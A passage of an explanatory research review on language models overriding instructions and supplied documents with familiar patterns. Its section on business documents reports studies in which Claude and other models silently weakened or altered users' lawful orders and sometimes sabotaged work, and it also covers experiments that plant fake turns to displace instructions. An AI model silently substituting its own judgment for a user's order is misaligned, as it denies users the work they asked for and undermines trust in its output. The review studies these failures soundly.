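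Accuracy is also the wrong measure of whether a model follows the definition it is given. It measures agreement with the original labels, so a model should score higher by ignoring a wrong definition than by following it. A paired test would use only messages that require different labels under two definitions, such as the insult about poor aim. It would present each message under both definitions and check whether the model's label changes.

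The definition from Fox News comments worked slightly better than the correct definitions, at 82.6% against 82.0%. This supports the suspicion that some official definitions describe their labels poorly.

Stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition the prompt contained. Confidence doesn't need to fall when a model correctly applies the definition it received, but a user who pastes in the wrong policy can't detect the mistake from the confidence scores.

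### Silent changes to business documents

A contract or company policy gives a model many more places to depart from an instruction than a one-word label does. In *I Know Better Than You*, published in December 2026, AlShikh gave 15 models 145 lawful work orders across 12 business areas. The orders included drafting negotiated payment terms, writing a human resources policy and updating a company's internal software. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in how rival models perform.

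Models were expected to either write what the user requested or clearly separate their suggested changes from the main draft. A draft that weakened or altered the instruction without saying so counted as a "silent override". This category is broader than this report's definition of an override, because the altered text need not be the familiar version. Graders also have to judge whether a change affects the meaning. Adding "where reasonably possible" to a deadline weakens it, but a grader could see the phrase as ordinary legal caution, so the rates depend on how strictly the grader reads.

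Claude Opus 5.5 made silent changes in 62 of the 145 orders, or 42.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, or 29.7%. The other 13 models did so in 109 of 1,885 answers, or 5.8%. The highest rates among them were 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%.

These rates are percentages of all 145 orders, including those without a complete result. Leaving out the incomplete cases raises the rate to 46.3% for Opus and 35.8% for Fable, which implies that about 11 results were missing for Opus and 25 for Fable. The gap between the Claude models and the others is far too wide for missing results or chance to explain.

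| Business area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Human resources | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Finance and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |
| All 12 areas | 36.2% | 5.8% |

Judging from the percentages, each of these four areas had 12 or 13 orders. If so, the four areas account for about 67 of the 105 silent changes by the two Claude models. In the other eight areas, the Claude models' rate was about 20%, compared with 4% for the other models.

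### Customary wording or the model's own judgment

A silent change could come from a learned prior. If most payment clauses in the training text allow 30 days, a model may write 30 when the order calls for 90. The change could also come from something closer to a judgment that the requested term is unwise or unfair. Users may be able to fix the first problem with a clearer instruction, but the second may require explaining why the term is needed or using a different model.

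The large gap between models is evidence that customary wording is not the main cause. Developers train their models on broadly similar text, so all of them should favour standard clauses to some degree. Something in the later training of the Claude models is a more likely cause, but that training could just as easily have taught them to add protective wording by habit as to weigh each request.

A model acting on its own judgment might intervene most in law, human resources, healthcare and finance, where a harsh instruction can hurt someone. These fields also have a great deal of standard wording, so the business area alone does not show whether a model is using its own judgment or repeating familiar text.

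AlShikh also questioned the Claude models about 65 of the changes, over four turns each. In 75.4% of cases, the model explicitly admitted that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20.0%, it deflected, denied the edit or kept the caveats. These replies are weak evidence of why the models made the changes, because a model produces its explanation afterwards from the conversation, and the questions may have suggested the answer.

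A model confronted by an annoyed user will almost always apologise, even for a good decision, as Breunig (2026) also argues in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, a blog post about complaints that Claude silently sabotages users' projects. A control for AlShikh's interviews would therefore be to ask the same questions of models whose drafts had followed the order exactly. If many of those models also confessed to substituting their own judgment, the 75.4% would mean very little.

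Breunig suggests that models also make unrequested changes because developers train them to act without asking too many questions, which leaves them to fill every gap with a default choice. While running experiments with Claude, he found that a passing remark or a question for later could lead it to change several settings in the next run without telling him. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models, and reports that it also occurs in models with their safety restrictions removed. Written instructions to hold the settings fixed and change one at a time largely solved the problem. These are one user's observations, but they show that a silent change need not come from customary wording or an objection to the task.

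*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) offers more systematic evidence from workplace letters. Models wrote letters rehiring someone or announcements closing the role, after a conversation that had favoured one position. Of the 197 documents they delivered, 71 contained changes the user had not requested. DeepSeek altered 28 of 29 rehiring letters, mostly by adding apologies, self-blame or conciliatory phrases, but only 1 of 15 closure announcements.

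Such a one-sided pattern rules out random editing errors, but the other two explanations remain possible. DeepSeek may have treated reconciliation as the wiser course, or it may have followed convention, since letters that ask someone to come back often contain an apology and announcements about closing a role rarely do.

Gemini's changes are harder to attribute to the type of document, and look more like a response to the user's doubts than a return to standard wording. Gemini altered 7 of 15 letters in the condition where the user had wavered, sometimes by presenting the decision as provisional, but only 1 of 29 documents in the other conditions.

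*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports experimental cases in which frontier models sabotaged code or mislabelled material. A preference for customary wording would not readily explain this behaviour.

Models sometimes report such conflicts and still follow the instructions they were given. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 programming projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each added a feature to every project and followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code told the user about the mismatch in 79 of its 80 runs but still followed the file.

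Wu then added one sentence giving the existing code priority, and the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. The agents followed whichever source the instructions ranked higher, and Claude Code was open about the disagreement. But a choice between two programming conventions harms nobody, so the result doesn't show what the same agent would do with an instruction it had reason to object to.

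### Experiments that could tell them apart

Research on task gaming, in which an agent makes unfinished work look complete, faces a similar problem. The same behaviour could come from a crude habit, a misreading of the instructions or a response to how someone will check the work. Since the agent's written reasoning may omit the motive, a better method is to change one fact at a time, such as whether anyone will inspect the result, and see whether the behaviour changes, because a fixed habit should stay the same.

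The same method would work for business documents. Suppose a user tells the model to write a contract under which a large company pays a small supplier within 90 days. The usual term is 30 days, and the model writes 30.

| Change to the order | Expected if the model reverts to customary wording | Expected if the model acts on its own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for payment within 5 days | It writes 30 again | It keeps 5, which favours the small supplier |
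| Explain that the supplier asked for 90 days | It still writes 30 | It accepts 90 |
| State that a lawyer will compare the draft with the order | It still writes 30 | It may keep 90 or point out the change |

Asking for 5 days is the most informative of these changes. Both 5 and 90 are unusual, but only 90 hurts the weaker party, so a model that corrects both is following custom. The other two changes add text to the prompt, so they would need a control that adds an irrelevant sentence, like the clause about the couch's gray cover.

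A tester could also leave the payment term out of the order to see what the model writes by default. If the altered drafts match this default, a learned prior is the likely cause. If they contain a warning or an escape clause that the default lacks, the model has reacted to the instruction itself. The tester could then ask the model in a separate session whether each term is fair, to see whether it silently changes the terms it objects to or the terms that are unusual.

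The results may be mixed. Training can turn a once-sensible judgment into a routine, so that a model adds the same protective clause whether or not anyone needs protection. Its answer would then change with the type of document but not with the explanation that the supplier had asked for 90 days.

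## Experiments that plant the competing pattern

Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model learned from, so they can only guess whether a familiar phrase or fact caused a wrong answer. Some researchers avoid this problem by planting the competing pattern themselves, in the training data, in earlier turns of a conversation, or in a document the model has to read. They can then change the pattern and see whether the answers change with it.

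### Sentence structures tied to subjects

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, trained models on facts whose sentence structure indicated their topic. The facts paired items from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and covered places, people, organisations and creative works. Each topic had its own fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, used sentences like "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". The wording was deliberately vague, so only the structure distinguished one topic from another.

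The researchers used 21,606 such examples to train three sizes of OLMo-2, an open model family, beyond its original training. They then tested each fact in five wordings, which they illustrate with a simpler question:

- the exact wording ("Where is Paris located?")
- synonyms ("Whereabouts is Paris situated?")
- a changed meaning ("Where is Paris undefined?")
- nonsense with the same parts of speech ("Quickly sit Paris clouded?")
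- a paraphrase with a different structure ("Can you tell me where to find Paris?")

They also put each fact into sentences borrowed from another subject. The borrowed sentences were just as vague, so the right answer stayed the same. The table shows how often the models gave the trained answer, first with the subject's own sentences and then with the borrowed ones.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
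|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 93%, 42% | 92%, 51% | 94%, 40% |
| Synonyms | 91%, 40% | 91%, 43% | 93%, 42% |
| Changed meaning | 90%, 41% | 90%, 49% | 93%, 56% |
| Nonsense | 24%, 25% | 22%, 27% | 13%, 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53%, 44% | 75%, 63% | 84%, 50% |

The models gave the trained answer almost as often when the sentence had the opposite meaning as when it had the original one. Memorising that Paris goes with France cannot fully explain this, because the rate fell sharply when the sentences were borrowed from other subjects. Larger models did better on paraphrases of the subject's own sentences, but size did not reliably help with borrowed ones.

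A trained model did answer "France" to the nonsense question, but nonsense wording produced the trained answer only 13–24% of the time, and no more often with the subject's own structure than with a borrowed one. So the sequence of parts of speech is not enough to trigger the answer. The models seem to have relied on something closer to a familiar, fluent sentence.

The experiment shows that an association in the training data can make a model largely ignore what a sentence means. A model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" has not strictly overridden a specification, because the question has no correct answer.

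To test models already in use, the researchers used FlanV2, a public training collection that fits examples into fixed templates. One of its tasks is to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For each example, they separated the templates on which a model succeeded from those on which it failed, then tested reworded versions of both. When the rewording used synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% on the first group and 36% on the second. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and 44%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

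This sorting alone produces part of the gap. A model that fails on a confusing template will probably also fail on a close rewording of it, regardless of what it learned in training. Shaib and colleagues also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on FlanV2, and they tested no reasoning models. It is therefore unclear how many errors in large commercial models come from links of this kind.

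### Earlier answers that break an instruction

Researchers can plant the pattern in a conversation without access to the model's training. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) began each conversation with an instruction, for example to answer every question with "USA". They then added 1 to 50 factual questions, each followed by the answer "EU", written as if the model had given it. Finally, they asked a new question and recorded whether the model answered "USA" or "EU".

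Neither word is a familiar answer to a question such as who wrote *Frankenstein*, so a preference for "EU" must be a shortcut the model learned from the conversation.

Five of the main instructions required a fixed reply like this one. Eight others required varied replies, such as a Russian translation of each question when the planted replies were in French. The researchers tested twelve conversation lengths, with 35 conversations for each length, model and instruction. The table gives results for eight of the thirteen models. "Half" is the smallest tested number of planted turns at which a model followed the instruction no more than half the time.

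| Model | Fixed replies, average | Fixed replies, half | Varied replies, average | Varied replies, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
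| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed replies, most models switched to the pattern quickly. After three planted turns, only six of the thirteen models still followed the instruction more than half the time. Llama 3.3 70B was the main exception and still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 turns. The decline was more gradual with varied replies. The averages give more weight to short conversations, because half of the tested lengths were eight turns or fewer.

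Each added turn also moves the instruction further from the final question, and models tend to follow instructions less closely in long conversations anyway. Distance may explain some of the decline at 30 or 50 turns, and a control with the same number of unrelated turns would measure how much. But distance can hardly explain a collapse after one to three short exchanges.

With fixed replies, models' scores had no significant correlation with their results on a test of scientific knowledge or a test of following instructions. When OLMo 3.1 32B had only been trained to imitate example responses, it followed the instruction in 4% of cases with both fixed and varied replies. After further training on pairs of better and worse responses, it did so in 11% of cases with fixed replies and 22% with varied ones. A last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, brought no further improvement.

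### When the pattern agrees with the learned prior

Camassa and Shiller also ran some instructions in two versions, with the requested and planted sentences swapped. In one version, the user asked for "The earth is round" and the planted replies were "The earth is flat". Models followed the instruction 33% of the time when it asked for the true sentence and 23% when it asked for the false one. In a similar pair, they followed it 32% of the time when it asked for "I love being helpful" and 18% when it asked for "I hate being helpful".

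A few models account for most of this difference. Over both pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give the true or positive sentence 87% of the time, but followed instructions to give the false or negative one only 6% of the time. Both versions had the same number of planted turns, so the gap came from the content of the sentences. The additive log-odds account predicts this if Opus has a strong prior for one of the sentences. As with the business documents, though, training might instead have taught Opus to object to the other sentence.

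The researchers then tested whether varied replies were harder to displace because they made the model pay more attention to the question or because of the variety itself. They added a task that required reading the question but answering with one word, "science" or "humanities", and tasks that required a few sentences on a fixed topic, regardless of the question. The table shows how often three models followed the instruction.

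| Required reply | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same word | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One word that depends on the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Sentences about animals | 40% | 94% | 73% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, reading the question helped a little and varied sentences helped much more. Camassa and Shiller suggest that identical replies are easy to copy. Part of a network can find earlier places where the same text occurred and repeat what came next, which is always "EU" when the replies are identical, but varied sentences offer no single word to repeat.

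Llama 3.3 showed the opposite effect, following the instruction much less often when it had to write sentences (51%, down from 99%). The researchers attribute its unusual results to scores so high that they left little room for improvement, but this does not explain the drop. Variety therefore protects only some models.

### Why a warning or written reasoning helps only partly

After 43 French translations and no complaint, French might be a reasonable answer, because the user seems happy with it. To rule out this explanation, the researchers tried telling the model in the instruction that they had written the earlier answers, that they would stop doing so at some point, and that it should then follow the original instruction.

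On the "USA" task, the warning raised the share of correct replies from 14% to 54% in Gemma-3 12B and from 8% to 35% in Gemma-3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved only from 37% to 46%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this drop to noise because they ran only 15 trials for each conversation length, but a drop that large across all lengths combined is very unlikely to be chance. The warning also mentions "EU", which may have made models more likely to write it.

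Reasoning before the answer had a larger effect. With fixed replies, it raised the average from 17% to 64% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4 70B, an open model. (The 17% is from the paper's comparison with reasoning. Its main results, shown in the tables above, give 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning.) With varied replies, reasoning raised GPT-5.2's average from 57% to 92%.

Hermes-4's written reasoning shows how it could still fail. In one case, it wrote that the user had asked for Russian but that this was probably a mistake, and it translated into French. In another, it wrote that every answer from then on should be "USA", then answered "EU". Misreading the user's wishes explains the first failure but not the second.

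These results suggest why warnings and reasoning are both incomplete remedies. A warning can correct a wrong guess about what the user wants, but the planted answers remain in the prompt, where the model can still copy them. When the model reasons, it restates the instruction shortly before answering, which probably gives the instruction more weight, but every previous answer in the conversation is still "EU".

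Models did not reliably predict whether they would follow the instruction. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time. Predicting also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally followed the instruction in 41% of cases, but in only 14% after predicting its answer.

The experiment shows that text in the conversation can cause a model to abandon a clear instruction, even without a learned prior favoring the wrong answer. It does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, where nobody writes dozens of wrong answers and presents them as the model's own. In a long task, a model's own early mistakes could have the same effect, but they would be less regular, and the results for varied replies suggest that most models would copy them less readily.

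### Documents that contradict memory

Many AI systems search for documents and add them to the prompt. If a user asks what a document states, the task specifies the document's answer, so answering from memory instead is an override. But if the user wants the truth, the document is only evidence, and the model should sometimes reject it. A test of conflicts between documents and memory has to make clear whether the model should report what the document states or what is true.

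In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how the size of the contradiction affects the answer. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, then altered the answer in each supporting document. They multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century and replaced names with slight, significant or comical variants. For example, Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

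In one question, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It answered 45 mg when given a document that listed 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg. Across the questions, models adopted the document's value less often the further it was from the correct one, much as distance changed the answers to the car wash question. They also adopted it less often when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

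When a model's answer from memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 31%. A simple remedy compared the probabilities the model assigned to its answers with and without the document, each relative to its usual levels, and kept the answer that scored higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 75%, but it also raised the rate at which the model wrongly rejected correct documents from 2.1% to 8.5%.

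The later paper *Task Matters* (2025) used a language model to rewrite passages so that they contradicted the model's answer more or less plausibly. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports one of its results for GPT-5.2. On questions that called for the model's own knowledge, accuracy fell from 89% to 34% when the prompt included a plausible contradiction.

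Jeripity Venkata also ran new tests using 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each prompt included a sentence with a false answer. In one condition, the model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. In another, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge instead of the document. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

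| Model | Famous facts, document only | Famous facts, after own answer | Obscure facts, after own answer | All facts, told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 72% | 95% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 71% | 95% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 95% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72% | 54% | 85% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94% | 43% | 64% | 71% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five gave the document's answer every time. So these conflicts produced almost no overrides in the strict sense, unlike the programs in which + meant minus, probably because a prior about who directed a film is far weaker than one about what a plus sign means.

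Part of the difference between famous and obscure facts arises because the models knew little about many of the obscure ones. Without a document, they answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek's low figures after its own answer also include many replies that gave neither answer.

The effect of answering first is harder to interpret. Jeripity Venkata takes it as a sign that answering makes the model draw on its memory. But the earlier answer also becomes part of the prompt, where the model can copy it, as it could copy the planted "EU". Quoting the model's earlier answer in the user's message had little effect on Claude and almost none on GPT-5.5, so the effect seems to depend on the answer appearing as the model's own turn.

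The wording of the question can matter as much as any of this. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. For one model, changing only the form of the question, for instance to "Of course, the capital of Poland is", shifted the rate of memorised answers by 80 percentage points according to the abstract and 95 according to the results.

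Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a correlation of 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for athletes' sports and books' authors. Part of this increase arose because many of the smallest models had not memorised any of the authors, so not all of it reflects stronger resistance in larger models. Later training had no consistent effect. For capitals, it made the Qwen3 models 10 points less likely to answer from memory, but the instruction-following Ministral-3 models 41 points more likely.

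Even irrelevant text changed how often models followed the false statement. When Fouilhé and colleagues put a paragraph about plant cells between the statement and the question, the share of answers that followed the statement rose from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model. The same change lowered the share by up to 28 percentage points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 in some Ministral-3 models. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will handle the same conflict in another prompt.

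The effect of false data can be small when the task is simply to put supplied data into words. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested this with true and altered facts about local Czech and Slovak subjects. Kimi K3, the language model chosen as judge for its agreement with human ratings, scored texts based on altered facts only 0.05 points lower on a scale from 1 to 5 than those based on true ones. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the gap was three to four times as large.

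### No fixed rule for trusting documents

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) explains why a rule such as "always trust the document" cannot work everywhere. Suppose a system gets +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for not answering, and let *r* be the share of documents that are right. For any fixed rule:

average score = *r* × score on right documents + (1 − *r*) × score on wrong documents

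A system that always repeats the document scores +1 when the document is right and −1 when it is wrong. If a fraction *r* of the documents are right, its average score is *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1. That is 0.8 when 90% of the documents are right, but −0.4 when 30% are, in which case the system would do better by never answering. To choose well, a system needs both an estimate of *r* and evidence about the particular conflict. These add in log-odds, as the prior and the instruction do in the formula for the π item.

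Pham Van and Tran kept each question the same and changed only the supplied facts, which were correct, missing, wrong or contradictory. On questions that a model could answer correctly by itself, Qwen3.5-35B was right only 8% of the time when the supplied facts were wrong, and Llama-3.1-8B 12%, although both were free to use their own knowledge. The figures rose to 67% and 32% when the models first wrote down what they knew and these notes were then weighed against the supplied facts.

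The same test shows a risk in strengthening the prompt's influence. The established method AdaCAD works much like the remedy that Douglas and colleagues proposed for strong priors, but it amplifies the document's effect more when the document and the model's memory disagree more. When the document contained wrong facts and Llama could answer the question without it, AdaCAD raised wrong answers from 20% to 70%, mostly on questions that the unmodified model had declined to answer. The size of the disagreement indicates a conflict but not which side is right. On correct documents, AdaCAD had the best score of any method.

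Because these experiments change only the document, they show that the document causes the change in the answer. They also suggest that recent commercial models more often follow a false document than ignore a true one, at least for simple facts. But the newest commercial models in these tests date from spring 2026, and single false sentences are much simpler than the long, partly correct pages that a search returns.

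### Components that recall and components that copy

We cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone where in its network the conflict arises. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each with two main kinds of component. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier parts of the text. *Feed-forward blocks* process each position separately and seem to hold much of what the model has memorised.

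Work from 2024 found two groups of attention heads in the later layers: *memory heads*, which promote the memorised answer, and *context heads*, which promote the answer in the prompt. Suppressing the memory heads makes a model rely more on the prompt, while suppressing the context heads makes it rely more on memory. This is consistent with two influences competing for the output.

Sun and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Jeripity Venkata, identified two ways a model can lose information from a document. The attention heads that should copy the information may fail to carry it through to the answer, or the feed-forward blocks may add so much memorised information that it overwhelms the information from the document. The first failure weakens the specification's influence and the second strengthens the prior's, but either can lead to the familiar answer.

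Fouilhé and colleagues studied when the conflict is settled. After each layer, they converted the network's intermediate state into probabilities for the two answers, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. This matches the location of the competing heads, although an earlier layer might hold the deciding information in a form that this method cannot detect.

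The division of heads into two groups is too simple. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that influential heads can carry both memorised and supplied information at once. According to Fouilhé and colleagues' description of this work, a head can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly, and the effect of suppressing several heads together is not always the sum of their separate effects. Suppressing a "memory head" may therefore help with one prompt and do harm with another. The paper instead proposes running the model twice and using selected heads from the first run to steer the second.

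In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) found that sufficiently large models internally represent a conflict between the prompt and what they have learned about code. This suggests that a model may write outdated code, such as a call to the removed pandas method, even though it represents the conflict.

But information inside a network doesn't necessarily affect its answer. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three models to predict which of two conflicting instructions would win. The classifiers were right 93–97% of the time, but equally accurate ones relied on different directions in those internal states. At least some of these directions may accompany the outcome without causing it.

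Changing the model's internal numbers is a stronger test. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted a small signal for a competing answer, such as New York instead of Paris. The answer flipped in 10.3% of cases when the instruction favoured the competing answer and in 1.4% when the instruction opposed it. The paper concludes that the model tracks the conflict and uses it to decide whether to follow the instruction. The additive account explains the difference more simply. If the instruction has already raised the odds of New York, the same small signal will more often be enough to change the answer.

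### The same training data, different rules

Even complete control over the training data may not determine which rule a network learns. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language in which a later statement replaces an earlier one. For example, a text might state three times that a door is red and then once that it is blue. The correct answer is blue, the latest value. But the latest value always appeared only once and the old one several times, so a network could also answer correctly by choosing the rarest value.

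The researchers trained 75 networks of 26 million parameters each, three on each of 25 versions of the data. Networks trained on the same version differed only in their random starting point and the random order of the data. All 75 answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test questions correctly, but this accuracy does not show which rule they had learned.

To find out, the researchers changed all but one of the old values to the new value. In the example, red would now appear once and blue three times. Blue is still the latest value, but red is now the rarest. If this edit raises the odds of red, rarity influences the network's answer.

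In one version of the data, the edit raised the odds of the old value in 10% of texts in one run, 48% in another and 98% in the third. Results differed by more than 30 percentage points between runs in 13 of the 25 versions. Both rules always gave the same answer in training, so the data favoured neither.

The data did affect how quickly the networks learned. Many began with a cruder shortcut, copying whatever value was a fixed distance from the end of the text. This worked a third of the time when the answer was equally likely to be at any of three distances. These networks then switched abruptly to looking up the right item, and they switched sooner when the data repeated the old values more often. The switch came after roughly 4,000 to 6,000 training steps with three repetitions, and after about 400 with twelve.

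In 32 of the 75 runs, measurements taken before the switch pointed clearly to the opposite rule, although the network had not yet learned to look up the item. Liao and Liang conclude that researchers should first check that the network has the ability they want to explain, then repeat such measurements over several training runs.

These networks are tiny, and the conflict is between two statements in one text rather than between a text and memory. But the argument does not depend on size. When two rules give the same answer throughout the training data, the data alone cannot determine which one a network learns. An explanation of how one model resolves a conflict may therefore fail for the next, even one trained on the same text. Developers can rarely afford to train a large commercial model several times to compare the results.

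## Do people and other pattern-completing systems do the same?

Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules, so failures in some models do not prove that every such system will fail. There is a more general argument, based on how these systems learn:

1. Training rewards the answer that is usual for similar inputs.
2. An unusual input mostly resembles usual ones.
3. Nothing in the system guarantees that a stated exception will outweigh the usual answer.
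4. Overrides should therefore occur wherever exceptions are rare.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the main statement of this view in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression means predicting the next token from the text so far. They argue that a language model remains a next-token predictor even when someone uses it to sort a list or decode a message, and that its errors reflect this origin. They compare these errors to back pain in people, whose upright spines evolved from those of four-legged animals.

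They predicted that a model would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty. They also predicted that it would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even if a fixed rule determines the answer and probability should not matter.

### Evidence from common and rare tasks

McCoy and colleagues tested the first prediction by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of similar tasks. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in five of the comparisons.

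| First version | Second version | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Sort numbers in ascending order | Sort them in descending order | 82% | 80% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into an invented variant | 39% | 13% |

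The two sorting tasks make the best comparison. In a large collection of web text, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 was much worse at sorting in reverse. Ascending and descending order came up about equally often, and GPT-4 handled both equally well, so reversing an order is not a problem in itself. The formula with 9/5 and 32 is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

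The second prediction also held. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the correct answer was a probable sentence, but only 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. In another example, when asked to count 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30, a number that appears much more often in text.

Most of these figures count every wrong answer, not only overrides, but some individual replies are clear overrides. Versions of Pig Latin differ in the ending they add to words that start with a vowel. When told to add "hay", GPT-4 turned "in" into "inay", the correct form in a more common version, instead of "inhay".

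A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. The model did almost equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, but a gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having it sort words that all began with *i*. Its accuracy also still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

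Nobody appears to have repeated these tests on the models of late 2026. The most recent evidence on frequency comes from *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), which tested whether models could restore scrambled Chinese, Japanese and Korean expressions. The models restored 30.2% of the most frequent expressions exactly, compared with 9.9% of the least frequent. Frequency still predicted success after controlling for how thoroughly the words were scrambled.

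### How well the premises hold

The frequency results support the first premise, but next-token prediction is only part of a modern model's training. Developers also reward models for following instructions and solving problems, and these rewards can favour the specified answer. McCoy and colleagues left this later training out of their analysis because it was much shorter. That was a reasonable choice in 2023, but o1-preview's improvement on rare tasks suggests that later training can have a large effect.

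*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that a problem's logical form helps predict whether a model will solve it, beyond what the probability of the text predicts.

The second premise holds for most of the tests described so far, because their designers kept the changes small. It also implies that weakening the resemblance should reduce the errors. Errors did fall when Malek and colleagues retold altered puzzles as new stories, and when Vo and colleagues cropped pictures so that the animal was harder to recognise.

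The third premise is true of a language model working alone, but not of every system that contains one. If a program sets `pi` to 462, the computer will use 462 every time. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that work this way, such as a Python interpreter. The model still has to copy the new value into the program, and the familiar value could override it at that step, but no later calculation can bring back the old value.

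Together, the three premises support a weaker conclusion, that overrides become more likely as the usual answer gets more dominant and the exception gets rarer. The exception can still win, even though nothing guarantees it. In the tests of false documents, all five models gave the document's answer every time when the prompt told them to use only the document.

### What an ideal predictor would do

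The main reply to the argument is that good prediction should prevent overrides. Text that follows a clear statement that π is now 462 usually uses the new value, so a perfect predictor of text would give 4 as the first digit. On this view, overrides come from too little training or capacity, and better models could avoid them.

McCoy and colleagues make a similar point with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

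The last term, the prior, is the probability of the answer as text, before considering the prompt. The middle term measures how well the prompt fits that answer. In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so the middle term should be zero for every other message, and the product should be zero however high the prior is. But a trained network only approximates these probabilities. It gives wrong messages a small value instead of zero, so a fluent wrong message can score higher than the correct one because its prior is higher. The researchers do not claim that models carry out this calculation.

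The invented example with π shows how good the approximation has to be. Before the redefinition, the model favoured 3 by 1,000 to 1. If 99% of texts containing a clear redefinition go on to follow it, an ideal predictor would favour 4 by 99 to 1 after the redefinition, which means multiplying the odds of 4 by 99,000. The model in the example had learned that redefinitions matter, but it multiplied the odds by only 200.

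Training may do little to correct this error, because it barely raises the average penalty. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of one in six, the penalty is about 1.8, compared with 0.01 for the ideal predictor. If such a case occurs once in a million tokens, fixing it lowers the average penalty by about 0.0000018. A general improvement of 0.00001 per token would lower it more than five times as much. A larger model with more training might eventually learn both, but it would probably learn the rare case late.

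The reply also assumes that people who write an exception usually mean it. That is a safe assumption when the exception is an explicit redefinition, but an ideal predictor of internet text might treat a one-word change to a famous riddle as a mistake and give the familiar answer. Better prediction would not help in that case, and developers would have to reward the model for answering the question as written.

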